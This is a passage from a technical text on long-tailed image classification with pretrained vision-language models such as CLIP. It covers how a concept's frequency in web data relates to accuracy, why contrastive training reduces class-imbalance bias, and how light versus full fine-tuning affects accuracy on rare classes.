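Extra common examples now reduce the error. With $\lambda = 1$ and five rare examples, increasing the number of common examples from five to 500 lowers the error from 6 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Even an unlimited number of common examples could not bring it much lower, because the noise from the five rare examples remains. In this model, common examples do harm only when the classifier gives them too much influence, while a shortage of rare examples limits even the corrected classifier.

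## Do large pretrained models still fail on rare classes?

Most of the networks described so far learned everything, or nearly everything, from the long-tailed dataset. Researchers now often start from a model pretrained on millions of web images, such as CLIP, and adapt it to the classes they need. This should help when a class has few examples, because the model already has features it could not learn from five photographs. But web data is also long-tailed, and the examples used for adaptation are often as unevenly spread across classes as before.

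CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into vectors of the same length. It trains on batches of images with captions. Each step makes an image's vector more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a photograph, one writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a duck", and computes its vector $t_k$. CLIP then predicts the class whose phrase has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector $z$:

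$$\hat y = \arg\max_k \frac{z \cdot t_k}{\|z\|\,\|t_k\|} .$$

The vectors $t_k$ replace the final layer's weight vectors, but they come from class names rather than from labelled images. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* reports that zero-shot CLIP scores 69.2, 67.6 and 67.7 per cent on the many-, medium- and few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT. The gap between common and rare classes almost disappears because CLIP never uses the long-tailed training set. But the web has many pictures of most classes that are rare in ImageNet-LT, so the result doesn't show that CLIP can learn a class from five images. A fairer test would use concepts that are also rare in the pretraining data.

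### Does accuracy follow frequency on the web?

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, counted how often ImageNet's classes occur in LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. They used one language model to generate synonyms of each class name, searched the captions for them, and used a second language model to discard irrelevant matches, such as tiger sharks for the class "tiger". The counts had a long tail, and models trained on LAION were less accurate on rarer classes. CLIP, which was trained on private data, showed the same pattern. Its average accuracy on ImageNet reached 80 per cent, but it scored below 10 per cent on more than ten classes, including the night snake. GPT-4V, a leading chat model at the time, also failed to recognise a night snake.

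Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 4,029 concepts, counting only examples where both the image and the caption matched the concept. If a concept occurs $f$ times in the pretraining data, average zero-shot accuracy is roughly

$$a + b\,\log_{10} f ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. Each gain of $b$ percentage points therefore takes ten times as many examples. The pattern remained after they removed the 50 million pretraining images most similar to the test images, and it also appeared in a model trained only on synthetic images and captions.

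They then collected 130,000 test images of 290 concepts that were among the rarest in all the pretraining datasets, such as the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these images than on ImageNet. The gap was narrowing among larger models, however, where each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

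These trends are averages over many concepts of similar frequency, and frequency predicts accuracy on a single concept much less well. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found 29 ImageNet classes that appear fewer than ten times in YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images. A CLIP model trained on that set reached at least 50 per cent accuracy on 12 of them. It scored 88, 94 and 100 per cent on the three classes that appear three times, and between 0 and 82 per cent on the six that appear once. The counts are based on captions, so they may miss some images of these classes.

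Models may also do worse on rare concepts partly because those concepts are harder to recognise, since many are species with common lookalikes. Changing how often a concept appears is therefore a better test of frequency's effect than comparing different concepts. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) showed a model rare concepts more often during pretraining on LAION-400M. The model did better on rare ImageNet classes than one that saw twice as many examples in total, and it lost almost no accuracy on common classes. Frequency during training therefore affects accuracy, though accuracy still rose with the logarithm of the original frequency.

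Some failures come from the class name rather than the image. Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most frequent synonym. For example, they replaced "cash machine" with "ATM", which is ten times as common in LAION. This raised accuracy without changing the model, so the image features must already have contained information that the model did not use when given the rarer name.

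### Rare labels and chat models

Chat models that accept images also do worse on rare categories. Researchers rarely know what these models were trained on, so *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) used the frequency of each emotion word in Google Books as a proxy for how often a model had seen that emotion. For both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy on an emotion correlated significantly with word frequency, in English and in Chinese. Word frequency is a crude measure of how many pictures of an emotion a model has seen, and common emotions may also be easier to recognise.

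Species names are even harder. *You May Speak Freely* (2025) notes that LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, could tell birds from other things almost perfectly but named only 1 to 2 per cent of iNaturalist species correctly. Part of the problem was the answer format, since accuracy on seven detailed recognition tasks improved substantially when the model first answered in its own words and a second step matched its answer to the list of classes.

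*FishNet++* (2025) tested open models on identifying fish from descriptions of 35,133 species, and all of them performed poorly. Qwen2.5-VL, which generates text, did best on frequent species, while SigLIP, which compares images with text as CLIP does, did best on rare ones. This fits a suggestion by Wen and colleagues that models which generate text may be more sensitive to rarity than models which compare images with text, but Qwen2.5-VL and SigLIP differ in too many other ways for the result to test it.

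*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) traces errors on fine-grained categories to several sources, including the visual features, how those features are linked to words, and the coverage of the training data. A low score on a rare label could come from any of these. The chat models named here date from 2023 to 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

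### Why training on captions reduces the effect of imbalance

CLIP is still less sensitive to class frequency than an ordinary classifier trained on similarly uneven data. To find out why, Wen and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 450,000 ImageNet images that had captions as well as class labels. Both used the same type of image network and the same augmentation. They then measured how strongly a class's frequency correlated with the model's accuracy on that class and with the number of images the model assigned to it.

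More descriptive captions weakened the correlation with accuracy. But even when every caption was a template containing only the class name, CLIP's predictions favoured common classes less than the ordinary classifier's did, so the wording of the captions could not explain this difference.

Wen and colleagues traced CLIP's lower bias to the number of classes that compete at each training step. An ordinary classifier compares every image with all 1,000 classes, while CLIP compares it only with the captions in the batch, and a batch of 1,024 images contained about 600 of the classes. When they made the ordinary classifier choose among a random subset of classes at each step, its bias fell to about the level of CLIP trained with template captions. Subsets of around 100 classes worked best.

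Their explanation is that a small subset protects a rare class from most of the common ones. A short calculation makes this more precise. Suppose that each image competes only with classes present in its batch, and that class $y$ is present with probability $q_y$, roughly independently of the others. The logits that minimise the loss are then

$$s_y(x) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log q_y + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for all classes. In ordinary training, every $q_y$ is 1 and the class prior stays in the logits. In a batch of $B$ images, a rare class is present with probability of about $B\pi_y$, so subtracting $\log q_y$ removes the prior just as logit adjustment does. The rare class's own images always raise its logit, but images of other classes can lower it only when the rare class is in the batch.

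The correction weakens for classes that appear in most batches. With 1,024 images per batch, a class with a prior of 0.1 per cent appears in about 64 per cent of batches, and one with a prior of 0.001 per cent appears in about 1 per cent. The correction therefore reduces the larger class's prior advantage from a factor of 100 to about 1.6. When two classes are both in nearly every batch, it hardly reduces the larger one's advantage.

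This mechanism corrects a bias but adds no information about rare classes. When Wen and colleagues cut the tail classes to one image each, a CLIP model trained from scratch failed on them too. It did much better with a frozen text network from the original CLIP, which had learned from far more data. An ordinary classifier could match this improved model only if it used CLIP's class-name vectors as a fixed final layer and also chose from a random subset of classes each time. The fixed layer alone barely helped.

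Larger pretraining sets made CLIP more accurate and less sensitive to class frequency. But models trained on at least 400 million pairs were still sensitive to it on some specialised datasets, including bird species, flowers and satellite images. The extreme imbalance of web data also made models more biased than a more even dataset of the same size did.

### Fine-tuning can undo what pretraining provides

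Fine-tuning continues a model's training on the target dataset and can change all of its parameters or only a few. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* compares several ways to adapt CLIP to ImageNet-LT. The table gives accuracies in per cent. All the fine-tuned versions use the logit-adjusted loss and initialise the final layer with the vectors for the class names.

| What training changes | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
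|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot) | 69.2 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| Final layer only | 77.6 | 73.7 | 68.0 | 74.4 |
| All parameters | 82.2 | 73.9 | 53.8 | 74.4 |
| Final layer and a few arbitrary parameters | 80.9 | 76.9 | 72.2 | 77.8 |
| Final layer and small added modules | 81.3 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 78.3 |

Full fine-tuning gives the best accuracy on common classes but makes CLIP 14 points worse on few-shot classes than it was before fine-tuning. It separates the classes well, but in tail classes it causes a mismatch between training and test features, called feature deviation. Light fine-tuning, which updates only a small number of parameters, largely avoids this. Updating an arbitrary small set of parameters works almost as well as using purpose-built modules, so how few parameters are updated seems to matter more than which ones.

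Even with good pretrained features, light fine-tuning still needs a correction for class frequency. A new final layer trained on CLIP's frozen features with plain cross-entropy reached a few-shot accuracy of 13.8 per cent, more than 50 points below the zero-shot result. Adding the small modules raised it to 33.7 per cent, and switching to the logit-adjusted loss raised it to 61.7. Starting from the class-name vectors brought it to 71.5, and averaging predictions over altered copies of each test image added the last two points.

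Even light fine-tuning that corrects for class imbalance can make CLIP misclassify images it classified correctly zero-shot. *CUE* finds many such errors on CIFAR-100-LT, mostly on tail classes, and the wrong prediction is usually a related class. It attributes these errors to labels that treat every other class as equally wrong. It therefore uses CLIP and a language model to identify related classes, and adds a loss that treats them as partly correct. Few-shot accuracy rose from 74.3 to 82.0 per cent, while medium-shot accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

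### When full fine-tuning is better

The best amount of fine-tuning also depends on how many classes are rare. In *LT-Soups*, Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues (2025) made 33 versions of CIFAR-100 by combining three imbalance ratios with eleven ratios of head to tail classes, from 19:1 to 1:20. They counted any class with more than 100 images as a head class. Averaged over all versions, light fine-tuning reached 76.4 per cent on tail classes and 84.3 on head classes, while full fine-tuning reached 70.2 and 87.0. Light fine-tuning was better overall when most classes were in the tail, and full fine-tuning was better when most were in the head.

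They then tried to combine the advantages of both by averaging the parameters of several fully fine-tuned copies of CLIP. Each copy trains on a subset of the data, with imbalance ratios of 1, 2, 4 and so on. Starting from the original parameters $\theta_0$, the method merges the copies in order of increasing imbalance:

$$\bar\theta_n = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_n + \lambda\,\bar\theta_{n-1}, \qquad \bar\theta_0 = \theta_0 ,$$

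where $\theta_n$ is the $n$th fine-tuned copy and $\lambda$ controls how much of the earlier copies remains. A final step retrains the last layer on all the data. The less imbalanced subsets discard many common examples but keep the rare ones, and the later subsets bring back some of what was lost.

On TinyImageNet-LT, a 200-class dataset, this gave 85.0 per cent on head classes and 75.2 on tail classes. Averaging the same number of copies trained on the full dataset gave 85.9 and 73.0, and averaging copies trained on balanced subsets gave 74.6 and 70.1. Discarding too many common examples therefore hurt results on tail classes as well as head classes, as in the eBird experiments.

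The harm from full fine-tuning depends on the training recipe. In Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' own runs on ImageNet-LT, full fine-tuning reached 63.9 per cent accuracy on few-shot classes, ten points higher than in the earlier comparison. Light fine-tuning still did better, at 71.5 per cent.

### How small is the gap now?

The next table compares LiVT, a network trained without outside data, with pretrained models. The figures for fine-tuning from ImageNet-21K, a labelled collection much larger than the usual 1,000-class ImageNet, come from *LIFT+* (2025). The last row comes from *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (2025), in which Chen, Qin and colleagues lightly fine-tuned three CLIP-type models and combined their predictions. Accuracies are percentages for many-, medium- and few-shot classes, in that order.

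| Method | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| No outside data | 73.6 / 56.4 / 41.0 | 78.9 / 76.5 / 74.8 |
| CLIP, light fine-tuning | 81.3 / 77.4 / 73.4 | 74.0 / 80.3 / 82.2 |
| ImageNet-21K model, light fine-tuning | – | 74.5 / 81.5 / 82.4 |
| CLIP, averaged copies | 81.2 / 76.1 / 70.7 | 76.7 / 78.5 / 78.2 |
| Three models, light fine-tuning | 82.2 / 78.8 / 75.0 | 82.3 / 81.7 / 82.4 |

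The combined models have the highest accuracies in the table. Their accuracy gap between many-shot and few-shot classes is 7 points on ImageNet-LT, compared with 33 for the network without outside data, and it disappears on iNaturalist.

The iNaturalist result is better evidence about learning from few examples. Chen, Qin and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP identified only about 4 per cent of species correctly, although it is good at recognising broader groups such as kingdoms and phyla. It therefore could not simply match photographs to species names it already knew. The use of scientific names may explain some of this failure, because earlier work cited by Parashar and colleagues found that common English names work better. After light fine-tuning, however, CLIP reached 82 per cent accuracy on species with fewer than twenty training images, 7 points more than the network trained without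 outside data. Pretraining had supplied general visual features, so CLIP needed the few labelled images mainly to tell the species apart.

The advantage shrinks, and can disappear, when the images look unlike those used in pretraining. Chen and Su (2026), in *SciLT*, compared lightly fine-tuned CLIP with a smaller network trained from scratch, using the logit-adjusted loss for both. CLIP had higher balanced accuracy on photographs of skin lesions (72.4 per cent, compared with 65.9 for the smaller network) but lower on chest X-rays (20.8 per cent, compared with 24.6). The networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain all of these differences. On the X-rays, features from CLIP's second-to-last layer gave 14.2 per cent accuracy on few-shot classes, compared with 11.3 for the last layer. The last layer may be too specialised for the kind of image used in pretraining.

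### Rare in both datasets

A class can be rare in pretraining, in fine-tuning or in both. Chen, Qin and colleagues could not inspect CLIP's pretraining data, so they separated the two effects by estimating the class priors CLIP had learned from it. On Places-LT, accuracy was lowest for classes that were rare in both datasets. Logit adjustment removed most of the bias caused by the fine-tuning data, but not the bias caused by pretraining. It also lowered accuracy on classes that had many fine-tuning images but were rare in pretraining.

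They also tried including the estimated pretraining priors in the loss. On ImageNet-LT, this raised few-shot accuracy only from 71.5 to 72.0 per cent. One possible reason is that a concept's rarity in pretraining affects the features. To evaluate the features without a trained final layer, they classified each test image by its nearest neighbours. Few-shot accuracy was 66.1 per cent after fine-tuning with cross-entropy and 66.4 with the logit-adjusted loss, so the correction had barely changed the features.

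Combining the three models helped more, raising few-shot accuracy to 75.0 per cent, compared with 72.6 for the best single model. The models share an architecture but were trained on different web collections, and before fine-tuning their accuracies on a given Places-LT class differed by 10 to 12 points on average. Chen, Qin and colleagues argue that each model learns only some of the cues for a rare class, so that one might learn a dog's head and another its body. Only part of the few-shot gain is likely to come from one model supplying cues that another missed, because combining models usually improves accuracy and many-shot accuracy also rose by almost 2 points.
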